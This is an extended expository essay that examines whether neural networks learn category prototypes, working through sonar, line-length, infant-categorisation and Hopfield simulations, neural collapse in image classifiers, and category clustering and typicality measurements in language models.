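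The network had 60 input units, two output units and up to 24 hidden units. Gorman and Sejnowski passed the training set through it 300 times and divided the data in two ways. First, they split the 208 returns at random into 13 groups of 16, then trained on 12 groups and tested on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested on every group. The network did badly on some of these splits, presumably because the test returns came from angles that the training set barely covered. The second time, they therefore sorted the returns into clusters by their distance from one another and divided each cluster between a training set of 104 and a test set of 104.

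| Hidden units | Random split: training (%) | Random split: test (%) | Balanced split: training (%) | Balanced split: test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.4 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 73.1 |
| 2 | 96.5 | 81.9 | 96.2 | 85.7 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 82.0 | 98.1 | 87.6 |
| 6 | 99.7 | 83.5 | 99.4 | 89.3 |
| 12 | 99.8 | 84.7 | 99.8 | 90.4 |
| 24 | 99.8 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 89.2 |

The best test result, averaged over ten runs with 12 hidden units, was 90.4%, or about 94 of the 104 test returns. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new return the label of the most similar stored one, got 82.7%, or 86 returns. Three trained people scored between 88% and 97% on samples of 100 signals, although they may have heard information missing from the 60 numbers.

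The balanced split gave better test results than the random one, even though it left the network with 104 training returns instead of 192, so how well the training set covered the range of returns mattered more than its size. The researchers used the distances between all 208 returns to make sure that those in the test set resembled some in the training set. The 90.4% therefore measures performance on new returns of that kind. On the random splits, which did not ensure this resemblance, the best result was 84.7%.

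With the balanced split, 12 hidden units raised test accuracy by 17 percentage points over a network with none. This gain doesn't establish that the problem needs a hidden layer, because the training of the network without one had probably stopped far short of the best boundary. Such a network can only divide its inputs with a flat boundary. By a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, a flat boundary in 60 dimensions can reproduce about 96% of all possible ways of labelling 104 points as mine or rock, provided that the points have no special alignment. Yet the network without hidden units got only 79.3% of its training returns right.

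*Characterization of the Sonar Signals Benchmark* (Torres-Moreno and Gordon, 1998) later showed that a single flat boundary separates all 208 returns by class. The number of dimensions doesn't explain this, because almost no random labelling of 208 points would be separable in that many dimensions. The hidden layer made a large difference under this training procedure, but the task didn't require one.

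Gorman and Sejnowski found that the hidden units had learned to detect particular features of the signal, and traced these features to the weights from the input. The features resembled those that human listeners said they used. This is evidence of a learned code, and nobody had specified the features in advance. But a feature is different from a prototype. A unit that detects one property of an echo may respond to some mines and some rocks, and the network combines several such units to get its answer.

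The accuracy figures don't establish even the first claim, because showing a prototype effect requires testing the network on a category's central member, and the published tests used only recorded returns. It isn't obvious what that member would be. The rock returns span 180 degrees of viewing angle and the cylinder returns span 90, and an average over all the angles could look unlike an echo from any one of them. The data had to be clustered before it was split, which suggests that each category has several centres. Churchland's reading, with one prototype for mines and another for rocks, goes beyond what these experiments measured.

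### Short lines and long lines

Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1991), in *Categorical Perception and the Evolution of Supervised Learning in Neural Nets*, measured distances in the hidden layer. They wanted to explain categorical perception, the tendency to see two members of one category as more alike than two equally different items on either side of a category boundary. For example, two yellows look more alike than a yellow and a green whose wavelengths are the same distance apart.

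The simulations used eight "lines" of different lengths, each coded on eight input units. In the place code, line 4 is 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. In the thermometer code, it is 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0. Each code also had a coarse version, in which activity spreads to neighbouring units, and a version in which neighbouring units inhibit each other, for a total of six codes.

A network first learned to reproduce its own input, a task called auto-association. The researchers then recorded the pattern of hidden activity for each line and calculated the distance between every pair of patterns. Next they added an output unit and trained the same network to call lines 1–4 by one name and lines 5–8 by another while still reproducing the input. They then measured the distances again. They trained 50 networks for each code and used each as the starting point for ten categorisation networks.

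With all six codes, categorisation moved lines with the same name closer together, lines with different names further apart, or both, as expected. The effect appeared as soon as a network could barely separate the categories, and grew with further training. It persisted with 12 hidden units, so it was not simply a result of squeezing eight inputs through a narrow layer.

The geometry of the hidden layer explains much of this. The activity of each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so with three hidden units each line is represented by a point inside a cube. Auto-association pushes the points apart, and with the place code they end up in the corners. The output unit needs a flat boundary that separates the short lines from the long ones. Such a boundary exists for only 14 of the 70 ways to assign four of the eight corners to the short lines. In the other arrangements some points have to move,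 and because they can't leave the cube, this tends to bring members of a category together.

The learning rule also pushes each point away from the border, most strongly when the point is close to it. In *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995) also found the largest changes in distance near the borders, using 12 lines in three categories. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that training draws members towards a central prototype, because there is no reason for such a pull to be strongest at the border. The clusters look more like a by-product of separating the categories.

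These experiments therefore partly support the second claim, that members of a category cluster in the hidden layer. The researchers measured distances between pairs of lines rather than distances from a class mean. They also measured compression relative to a baseline in which auto-association had already spread the lines apart. When they compared separate sets of networks, one trained only on auto-association and the other on both tasks, the compression was much weaker, and it was absent with some codes.

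The networks didn't need a hidden layer to sort the lines. In the thermometer code, input unit 5 is on for every long line and off for every short one, so a single connection from that unit would be enough. In the place code, each line has its own input unit, so a network can give it any name by setting one weight. The experiments show how a hidden layer changes when it has to support a categorisation, even one that a simpler network could learn.

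### Lines left out of training

In the 12-line version, Harnad and colleagues trained the network to name only the lines at the ends of each category (1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 12). They used the six lines in between for auto-association but not for training on names. The network put these six lines in the right categories with the coarse thermometer code but failed to do so with the plain place code.

This comparison shows that the generalisation came from overlap between the input codes. In the plain place code, any two different lines have an inner product of zero, so a training step on line 4 leaves the hidden activity for line 3 unchanged. The code contains no information about the order of the lines. The coarse place code adds this information by spreading activity to neighbouring positions. In the example that Harnad and colleagues give, line 4 becomes 0, 0.001, 0.1, 0.99, 0.1, 0.001, 0, 0.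 Its overlap with the next line is then about a fifth of its overlap with itself, so what the network learns about one line partly carries over to its neighbours.

In the eight-line experiments, the compression extended to untrained lines only with the coarse codes. The lines also overlap in the plain thermometer code, so overlap alone was not sufficient for this.

The untrained lines lie in the middle of their categories, so this tests the network on central members whose category labels it was never given. The result is not evidence of a prototype effect, however. Harnad and colleagues report that the network classified the middle lines correctly, but they do not report that it classified them better or more strongly than the lines at the ends. A network that had learned only the category borders would also classify the middle lines correctly, since any line between two short lines in length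 is also short.

### Cats, dogs and babies

Researchers later used networks of this kind to model how babies form categories. In the 1990s Paul Quinn and his colleagues showed three- and four-month-old babies a series of cat photographs, then a new cat next to a dog. The babies looked longer at the dog, which suggests that they had formed a category of cats that excluded dogs. Babies who had first seen dogs did not look longer at a cat than at a new dog.

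In *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, Mareschal, French and Quinn (2000) found this asymmetry in an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input through a hidden layer. The inputs were ten measurements from each photograph the babies had seen, such as ear length and the distance between the eyes. They treated a large reproduction error as equivalent to a long look. After training on cats, the network reproduced new cats well and dogs badly, but after training on dogs, it reproduced cats about as well as new dogs.

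The asymmetry arose because the dogs in the photographs varied more than the cats, and most of the cats' measurements fell within the dogs' range. If the cats lie between 4 and 6 on some scale and the dogs between 2 and 10, a dog at 9 is far outside the cat training set, but a cat at 5 is well inside the dog range. *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization by 3- to 4-Month-Old Infants* (French, Mareschal, Mermillod and Quinn, 2004) tested this explanation by choosing and altering pictures so that the cats varied more than the dogs. The asymmetry reversed in both the networks and the babies.

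A model that stored only the average cat or the average dog wouldn't predict this asymmetry, because the distance between the two averages is the same in both directions. The model also needs some record of how widely the members of each category spread. The autoencoder learns this spread because it trains on all the members.

This result is more informative than the one from the fifty artificial dogs, because these networks generalised to photographs they had not trained on and the researchers had not generated the animals from a prototype. But the researchers chose the ten measurements, and so decided in advance what could make two animals similar. Without the hidden layer, each input unit could connect straight to its own output, and the network could copy any animal perfectly, so none would count as new. But the asymmetry concerns what falls inside a category, and the tests don't show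 that the network compares an animal with the centre of a category.

Quinn and Johnson (1997), in *The Emergence of Perceptual Category Representations in Young Infants*, trained networks on measurements of animals and furniture. The networks learned to separate mammals from furniture before they separated one kind of mammal from another, and they extended the categories to new examples. Quinn and Johnson later reported a matching result in two-month-old babies, who formed a category of mammals that excluded furniture but not yet a category of cats that excluded other mammals. According to Saxe and colleagues' theory, this order arises because a network learns the strongest distinctions in its data first. The order is evidence about how the categories develop, but it does not establish whether a prototype represents each one.

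### Prototypes as stable states

A Hopfield network makes the idea of storing a prototype more concrete. Like McClelland and Rumelhart's module, it has connections between all its units and, in the standard version, no hidden units. Each unit is either +1 or −1. The network takes a starting pattern and repeatedly sets each unit to the sign of its weighted input until no unit changes. The final pattern is a stable state. Training usually aims to make every training pattern stable, so that a damaged copy returns to the original.

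Very similar training patterns normally interfere with one another, which ruins this kind of memory. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) showed in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* that the interference can be useful. When a network stores many noisy examples of one pattern, the interference can make the pattern itself a stable state, even though it was never in the training set.

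The additive rule from the previous section shows why. Suppose a network has N units and stores n examples, each made by flipping every value of a prototype p with probability f. If the network starts at p, the examples push each unit towards its value in p with an average strength of

n · N · (1 − 2f)²

One factor of 1 − 2f comes from how closely each example matches p as a whole, and the other from how often the examples have the right value at the unit in question. The random part of the push grows more slowly, as in Knapp and Anderson's memory.

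Suppose a network has 100 units, a flip probability of 0.2 and 50 unrelated patterns stored in the same weights. With ten examples, the average push is 360 and the random part is typically about 170, so one or two units will probably flip and the prototype isn't quite stable. With 40 examples, the average push is 1,440 and the random part is about 320, so the prototype is almost certain to be stable.

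The network changes each stored example into something closer to the prototype. At a unit where one of the 40 examples differs from the prototype, that example's own trace pushes with a strength of 100 to keep its value, while the other 39 together push the opposite way with an average strength of about 840. McClelland and Rumelhart's module, by contrast, could distinguish Rover from the typical dog because its learning rule corrected errors and Rover had his own name.

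McAlister and colleagues derived a condition for the prototype to be stable, based on the number of examples, the noise in them and the number of unrelated patterns, and their simulations matched it. The researchers also stored several prototypes in one network and measured how many starting patterns ended up at each. More starting patterns ended up at a prototype when it had more examples and when those examples were more alike.

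Among these simulations, this is the clearest case of a network that contains an unseen prototype and uses it. A new, distorted member of the category starts near the prototype and moves to it, so its starting point decides the outcome, much as the fourth claim proposes. But the fourth claim is about closeness in a hidden layer, and this network's prototype is a pattern over the same units that receive the input. The researchers also generated the examples by adding independent noise to a prototype, as in the fifty-dog simulation and Posner and Keele's dot patterns, so the category was certain to have a centre for the network to find.

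## Measurements of trained image classifiers

When an image classifier trains on photographs for long enough, its last-hidden-layer activations for the training examples of each class often cluster closely around the class mean. This happens even though photographs of dogs, unlike the patterns in most of the small simulations, are not noisy copies of a single prototype. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this pattern neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). It is the closest modern counterpart to the idea that a network learns prototypes.

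Papyan and colleagues tracked the last hidden layer, which feeds the linear readout, through what they call the terminal phase of training. This phase begins when the network labels essentially all its training images correctly. Common practice was to keep training past that point because the loss (the number that training reduces) is still above zero.

### The four parts of the pattern

Let h be an image's activity in the last hidden layer, m(c) the class mean of class c, and m₀ the average of all C class means. Write r(c) = m(c) − m₀ for a class mean as seen from that overall average. In the limit of long training:

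1. The spread within each class vanishes. The average of |h − m(c)|² over the training examples goes to 0.
2. The class means become equally long and equally separated. |r(c)| is the same for every class, and the cosine of the angle between any two of the r(c) is −1/(C − 1).
3. The readout weights line up with the class means. w(c) = α · r(c), with the same α for every class.
4. The network chooses the class with the nearest mean. The c with the largest w(c) · h + b(c) is also the c with the smallest |h − m(c)|.

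With two classes, the second part puts the means on opposite sides of m₀. Seen from m₀, three means are 120° apart and form a triangle, and ten means are about 96° apart. These are the widest equal angles possible. If C vectors of length 1 all have the same cosine x with one another, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)x. This can't be negative, so x can't be below −1/(C − 1).

The third part matters most for the prototype claim. In neural collapse, the centres implied by a linear readout are the averages of the network's training examples, whereas in general they can lie far from the data.

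Complete collapse would also erase more differences than any psychologist's prototype does. Every training photograph of a bird would produce the same hidden activity, so among the training examples a penguin would be as typical a bird as a robin. Cats would be as far from dogs as from trucks, because the labels have nothing in common. Saxe and colleagues' network, by contrast, kept the canary close to the salmon because the two shared features.

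### The measurements of 2020

Papyan and colleagues trained three network designs that had won image-recognition contests (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets, ranging from handwritten digits (MNIST) through small colour photographs in ten or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) to ImageNet. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of training images. They trained 480 networks with different learning rates and kept the one with the best final test result for each pairing of design and dataset. Training lasted 300 passes through ImageNet and 350 through each of the other datasets.

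All four parts generally became more pronounced as training went on, including long after errors on the training images had disappeared. To test the fourth part, they computed the class means from training images only, then counted how often the network's label for a held-out image differed from the label of the nearest class mean. The disagreement shrank towards zero during training.

Accuracy alone accounts for some of that agreement. Two rules that each label 89% of the images correctly, roughly the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks, must give the same label to at least 78%. Disagreement can get close to zero only if the rules also make the same mistakes, so a value that low is evidence that the class means describe the network's choices. It doesn't show that those choices are correct. The ImageNet DenseNet ended with a test accuracy of 62.4%, so if it agreed fully with the nearest-mean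 rule, more than a third of the test images lay closest to the wrong mean.

Papyan and colleagues argued that collapse improves generalisation. During the terminal phase, from the first pass with no training errors to the last pass, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points. It rose from 88.7% to 89.4% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet but fell from 65.0% to 62.4% for the ImageNet DenseNet. The networks had gained nearly all their ability to label new images before this phase began. Papyan and colleagues also found that the smallest change to an image that would alter its label became larger during this phase, which is a more substantial benefit.

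### Why training favours it

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. If z(c) is the network's score for the right class, the loss on one example is

log(1 + sum over wrong classes c′ of exp(z(c′) − z(c)))

To explain collapse, theorists pretend that training can set the hidden activity of each training image directly, like a weight. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Diagonalizing the Softmax*, set out this model. The loss falls whenever the right score moves further ahead of the others, and it never quite reaches zero, so the weights and activities keep growing. Their directions can still settle. The best arrangement is the one that gives every right answer a lead of at least 1 for the smallest total size:

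minimise ½ · sum of |w(c)|² + ½ · sum of |h|²

subject to (w(c) − w(c′)) · h ≥ 1 for every example of class c and every other class c′

When the readout weights are fixed, each example's h is the shortest vector that satisfies its conditions, which are the same for every example of a class. Only one vector can be the shortest, because if two different vectors were tied, the point halfway between them would also satisfy the conditions and would be shorter. All the examples of a class therefore end up at the same point, and the spread within the class vanishes.

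The alignment between weights and activities can be shown with two classes that have weights w and −w and activities h and −h. The correct class then outscores the other by 2w · h, which for vectors of fixed length is largest when w and h point in the same direction. With more classes, the closest pair requires the longest vectors to reach a given lead, so the arrangement that allows the shortest vectors spaces all pairs equally.

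Earlier work had proved that collapse is the best solution to this problem, but not that training finds it. Garrod and colleagues proved that training reaches collapse if it is idealised as infinitely small steps. Their proof requires equally large classes, a number of classes that is a power of two, and specially chosen starting weights. Even then, progress towards collapse can become extremely slow, and with eight or more classes, training from some starting points first moves away from it.

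Garrod and colleagues point out that the model is the same as a linear network with one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each training image. Like Saxe and colleagues' network, it therefore makes no prediction about a completely new input. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites later proofs for more realistic networks, both wide networks trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and deep ResNets and transformers.

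### Random labels

If collapse depends only on the labels, it should also appear when the labels are meaningless. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023), Yang, Steinhardt and Hu draw this conclusion from the theory and report that Zhu and colleagues supported it in 2021 by training networks on random labels.

A network trained on random labels can memorise them, but nothing in a new image indicates which label it would have received. With ten equally common labels, accuracy on held-out images can't be expected to exceed 10%. If the training images still form ten tight clusters, such clusters can't explain why a network generalises.

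Yang and colleagues tested partly random labels by splitting each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in two at random and training networks on the resulting 20 labels. An aeroplane, for example, was labelled "aeroplane A" or "aeroplane B" by chance. The hidden activities first gathered into ten clusters, one for each real class. They separated into 20 only later, once the network had learned all its training labels. Only the grouping into ten helps with new images, yet the later stage is more collapsed by the usual measures. Even at the end, the two halves of a real class remained closer to each other than to other classes.

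### Held-out images

Most of the early papers on collapse measured only training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, treated training and test images separately. They measured spread as

average of |h − m(c)|² / average of |m(c) − m₀|²

and computed it once for the training images and once for the test images, using the test images' own class means the second time. They call it strong test collapse if every new image lands on the point for its correct class, and weak test collapse if it lands on any one of the C points, right or wrong.

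They argue that strong test collapse is impossible in practice. Their definition requires it for training sets of every size, so a network that had seen only ten images would have to send every new image to the correct point. Weak collapse is possible in principle, but they didn't find it. They trained three network designs on each of five datasets until the training loss was close to zero, and the test images' spread didn't become negligible in any of the 15 cases. Even the training images kept a noticeable spread in some cases on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (another set of photographs).

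The spread of the test images can also fall while that of the training images rises, as happened when Hui and colleagues increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. They expect the training spread to vanish eventually for every size of training set, so its rise may only show that larger sets take longer.

Collapse on the training images is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. A network could collapse its training images perfectly and still classify all other images at random. Networks trained on each image at most once don't reach collapse, but Hui and colleagues cite experiments in which such networks did as well on new images as networks that had fitted their training sets completely.

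The nearest-mean rule labels a new image correctly if the image lies nearer to its own class mean than to any other, even if it doesn't land exactly on that mean. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022) treats this as a separate property, weaker than landing on the mean, and requires it only of most images. Papyan and colleagues' test on held-out images is therefore compatible with images spread widely around their class means.

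The images that a network misclassifies may lie near the borders between classes. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a network's predictions at many points in its training with its final ones. The predictions changed more for test inputs that the final network got wrong than for those it got right. They tracked only the angles between readout weights and assumed the rest of the neural collapse pattern, so they didn't measure how the inputs cluster.

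### Classes the network has never seen

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked why a network trained on one set of classes can learn new ones from a handful of examples, and they measured the spread of each pair of classes as

V = (s₁² + s₂²) / (2 · |m(1) − m(2)|²)

where s² is the average squared distance of a class's images from their mean. If s is 1 for both classes and the means are 10 apart, V is 0.01.

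Galanti and colleagues first argue that, for a class in the training set, the mean and spread over many training images are usually close to those over all possible images of that class. V on new images therefore exceeds V on the training images by an amount that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training images. They then apply the same reasoning to whole classes. If the training classes and the new classes are random draws from one large population of classes, the gap in V between them shrinks as the number of training classes grows. This step also requires the hidden layer to keep the means of the new classes apart, which they acknowledge is not guaranteed.

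A small V makes a nearest-mean rule reliable. With k classes and n labelled examples of each, the expected error is provably at most 16(k − 1) · V · (1 + 1/n). For five classes and five examples of each, this bound is 76.8 · V, which guarantees an expected error below 20% only if V is below 0.0026. The guarantees are much better under the assumption that each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud.

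Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes. During training, V fell for both the training images and new images of the same classes. Networks trained on more classes also had lower V and higher accuracy on entirely new classes. A new linear readout on the old hidden layer, fitted to five labelled examples of each of five new classes, was correct about 72% of the time on Mini-ImageNet, where guessing would give 20%. But V for new classes stayed large relative to V for the training classes on every dataset except EMNIST, which consists of handwritten characters.

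Hui and colleagues don't count this as collapse, because they require the spread to vanish as training continues on a set of fixed size. The two sets of measurements are compatible. Held-out images gather around class means, more tightly when the network was trained on more images, but they keep a spread that further training doesn't remove. This looser clustering of new images is better evidence than the tight clustering of training images for the second of the four claims, that members of a category cluster round a centre.

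### What survives inside a class

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a collapsed class is a single point. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs with little in common: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained the networks using only the five merged labels. By the usual measures, a ResNet-18 collapsed to five equally spaced clusters.

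Each of these clusters contained two smaller ones. To test how much information they held, Yang and colleagues used a standard method to reduce the hidden activities to two dimensions, then had a clustering program divide each merged class in two without seeing the original labels. They trained a linear readout on the ten resulting groups, and it labelled over 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They matched the groups to the original class names in whichever way gave the best score, but that can't account for such high accuracy. If each pair of classes had collapsed to a single point, no readout could have got more than 50% right.

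The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the training images. The remaining spread within each merged class is tiny compared with the distance between merged classes, so measures of overall collapse don't detect it. A readout can still use this spread because larger weights amplify small differences.

The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and it was weaker when the merged classes were naturally similar. With CIFAR-100's official groupings, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together but apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains, and crabs stayed mixed with lobsters. The last hidden layer of these networks therefore stores coarse information about how the images differ, rather than only one centre per label.

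Information about differences within a class is useful for later tasks. Hui and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two broad groups, such as animals and vehicles, and then retrained them on the original classes. Networks with more collapse on the first task were less accurate on the second.

### How far ordinary training gets

The 2020 measurements showed networks moving towards collapse, but Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (May 2026) report in *Neural Collapse by Design* that ordinary training with cross-entropy often stops well short of it. They attribute this to the network's freedom to change the lengths of its hidden activity and readout weight vectors. Multiplying the hidden activities by ten and dividing the readout weights by ten leaves every score the same but reduces the penalty on the readout weights to a hundredth. Making the scores larger also reduces the loss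 without improving any angle. They therefore fix all these lengths at 1, so that only directions can change. They tried several losses of this kind, including their own, NONL.

| | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, NONL | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, NONL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of directions among class means (full collapse: 9 and 99) | 8.6 | 9.0 | 57.1 | 99.0 |
| Mismatch between hidden activity and readout weights (full collapse: 0) | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
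| Accuracy (%) | 94.6 | 94.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 |

The first two rows concern training images. Training with cross-entropy came close to spacing the classes equally when there were ten, but was far from it when there were 100. The hidden activities didn't match the readout weights in either case. Koromilas and colleagues also report that the remaining spread within a class had an effective dimension of 22.5 on CIFAR-10 and 96.4 on CIFAR-100. These figures measure the number of directions in the spread, not its size, so they don't conflict with earlier reports that the spread becomes small.

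They are promoting their own method and present the gains in accuracy as a reason to use it. The small size of the gains is more informative for the prototype claim. On CIFAR-100, the mismatch almost disappeared, but accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points. The cross-entropy network already labeled new images nearly as well, even though its readout weights were far from its class means.

Moving closer to collapse does not have a consistent effect on later tasks either. When Koromilas and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted new readouts for eight other datasets, NONL averaged 70.7% and cross-entropy 67.0%. An older method that fixes the readout weights at equal spacing from the start averaged 54.6%. Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed networks may have trouble distinguishing subclasses within a broad class, the kind of task Hui and colleagues used.

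One of their experiments does use class means to classify. In supervised contrastive learning, a network without a readout learns to place images of the same class close together and other images further apart. Researchers normally train a readout afterwards, but Koromilas and colleagues used the class means as its weights instead. Accuracy was the same as with a trained readout on three datasets, including the full ImageNet (75.1%), and higher on a 100-class version of ImageNet (86.8% against 84.8%). The comparison isn't exact, because the trained readout takes its input from an earlier layer.

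The fourth claim is true of this classifier by design, because the classifier computes its answer from how closely a new image's direction matches each class mean. An ordinary classifier's score doesn't measure closeness to the class mean, even when collapse is complete.

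## Measurements of language models

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its output layer has one unit for each token, including one for writing the word "bird". Unlike an image classifier, it has no output for classifying something as a bird, and its training data has no category labels. If the members of a category still cluster in its hidden layers, the clusters come from how people write about those members.

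### Finding a centre

Most current language models are stacks of layers, and each layer produces a list of activities, or vector, for every token in the text. A researcher therefore has to choose a text, a layer and a token to get one vector for a robin. Doing the same for other birds gives vectors h₁ to hₙ, whose average is the centre of the category. A new item then goes to the category with the most similar centre, as in the nearest-mean rule. Researchers often measure similarity with the cosine, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which depends only on their directions.

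The item under test has to stay out of the average. If m is the average of n members including h, and m′ is the average of the other n − 1, then

h − m = ((n − 1)/n) · (h − m′)

When a category's centre is the average of its ten items, each item is 10% closer to that centre than it would be if it were left out of the average. Its distances to the centres of other categories don't change. Leave-one-out testing removes this bias by recomputing the category's average without the item being tested.

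Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used this method on everyday objects. A word like "bat" has more than one meaning, so they gave the model definitions instead of words. Each prompt contained one or more example definitions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, and ended with a new definition and an arrow. Their main model was Llama 3 70B, which has about 70 billion weights and was trained only to predict the next token. It continued with the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24. They took each object's vector from the second-to-last layer at the final arrow, just before the model produced the word.

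The objects came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 objects that people have sorted into categories such as animal, tool and furniture. Xu and colleagues used two versions of the categories and removed from each any subcategories, objects that belonged to several categories, and categories with fewer than ten objects.

| | Original categories | Extended categories |
|---|---|---|
| Categories kept | 18 of 27 | 23 of 53 |
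| Objects kept | 1,112 | 962 |
| Correct by nearest prototype (%) | 92.37 | 90.87 |
| Correct by exemplars (%) | 88.63 | 87.46 |

The nearest-prototype rule made about 88 mistakes on the 962 objects. The filtering made the task easier, because an object that people place in two categories probably lies between two centres. The accuracy applies only to clear members, and for the extended set the filtering removed nearly half of the database.

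The exemplar method scored each category by averaging exp(−β · d) over its members, where d is 1 minus the similarity. Xu and colleagues tried many values of β and kept the most accurate, which was 100. At that value, a member whose similarity is lower by 0.05 counts about 150 times less, so the score depends almost entirely on the nearest few members. Choosing β on the test data should have favoured the exemplar method, yet it still scored three to four points lower. One possible reason is that averaging puts large categories at a disadvantage. A very close neighbour counts a tenth as much in a category of 100 as in a category of ten, whereas in the summed version described earlier, it counts equally in both.

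These centres don't depend much on the particular examples in the prompt. Xu and colleagues calculated the similarity of every pair of objects and compared the results with those from a prompt containing 120 examples. The rank correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

### Boundaries and typicality

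In the nearest-prototype test, researchers supply the human categories and check whether items lie close to the right centres. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could find the categories in the vectors without being given them. They studied more than 40 models with between 300 million and 72 billion weights. Their 1,049 items in 34 categories came from psychology experiments published by Eleanor Rosch in 1973 and 1975 and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978. People in those experiments rated how typical each item was of its category.

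Shani and colleagues took vectors from the input layer, which assigns each token the same vector regardless of the surrounding text, and from the hidden layers, after the model had processed a sentence such as "This is a robin." They then grouped the vectors into clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest cluster average and recomputes the averages. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories.

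Agreement with the human categories is measured here by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. Across models, the score in the best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, scored 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times its size. In saved copies of OLMo-7B, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 over the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

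The input-layer figures are less reliable. The main text gives an average of about 0.45, but almost no values in the paper's detailed table are above 0.2, and all the values for Llama 3.1 70B are below 0.04. The evidence for human-like boundaries therefore comes mainly from the hidden layers.

Even without the differences in items and prompts, an agreement of 0.55 would be compatible with the 90% accuracy that Xu and colleagues found. For example, if animals form two tight clusters, mammals and fish, k-means may separate them and merge two other categories, but most animals could still be closer to the average of all animals than to the average of any other category.

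Agreement on typicality was much weaker. Shani and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between people's typicality ratings and each model's cosine similarities. The table gives some of their results and the year of each set of ratings. "Hidden" means the layer that best matched the human categories.

| Model | Input, 1973 | Input, 1975 | Input, 1978 | Hidden, 1973 | Hidden, 1975 | Hidden, 1978 |
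|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| T5-large | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.44, 0.35 and 0.44. The 1973 set has only 48 items, so a correlation there has to be nearly 0.3 to be unlikely to arise by chance. For most models, the layer that separated the categories best carried even less information about typicality than the input layer. This resembles neural collapse, in which differences within a class shrink, although these models were not trained on the category labels.

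It isn't clear exactly what the similarities measure. According to the main text, Shani and colleagues compared each item with the category's name, such as "robin" with "bird". According to the captions of the result tables, they compared each item with the centre of its cluster. These tests differ because the vector for the word "bird" reflects how people use that word and need not be near the average of the birds. If they used the name, the low correlations don't show whether typical birds lie nearer the centre. The captions also describe higher human scores as meaning less typical items. A positive correlation would then mean that less typical items tend to have higher similarities, so Shani and colleagues presumably reversed one of the scales.

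The prompt may matter too, since "This is a robin." doesn't require a model to represent how typical a robin is. Xu and colleagues asked directly for ratings, such as the size of each animal, after giving the two extremes as examples. They subtracted the vector for an ant from the vector for a whale to get a size direction, then measured how far along it the other animals lay. Over 52 combinations of category and feature, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, or 0.80 without the two extremes. Llama 3's hidden layers can therefore represent fine differences within a category when the prompt calls for them. However, size is different from typicality, and a direction from small to large has no special point in the middle.

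Shani and colleagues also conclude that models compress categories more efficiently than people do. Part of their score is the average squared distance of items from the centre of their cluster, and lower scores count as more efficient. The models' clusters come from k-means, which chooses clusters to keep that distance small. These clusters should do better on this measure than categories that people formed for other purposes, so the result is weak evidence about how efficiently models or people compress categories.

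### Typicality in a model's output

Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, studied narrower categories, in Italian. They asked 365 people to list kinds of 187 ordinary things, such as dogs or glasses. They scored the answers by availability, which is high when many people name an item and name it early. For each category, they gave eight models two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one with the most available item and one with the least. A model got the pair right if the sentence with the most available item had the lower perplexity, meaning the model gave its words higher probabilities on the whole, so guessing would get 50% of the pairs right.

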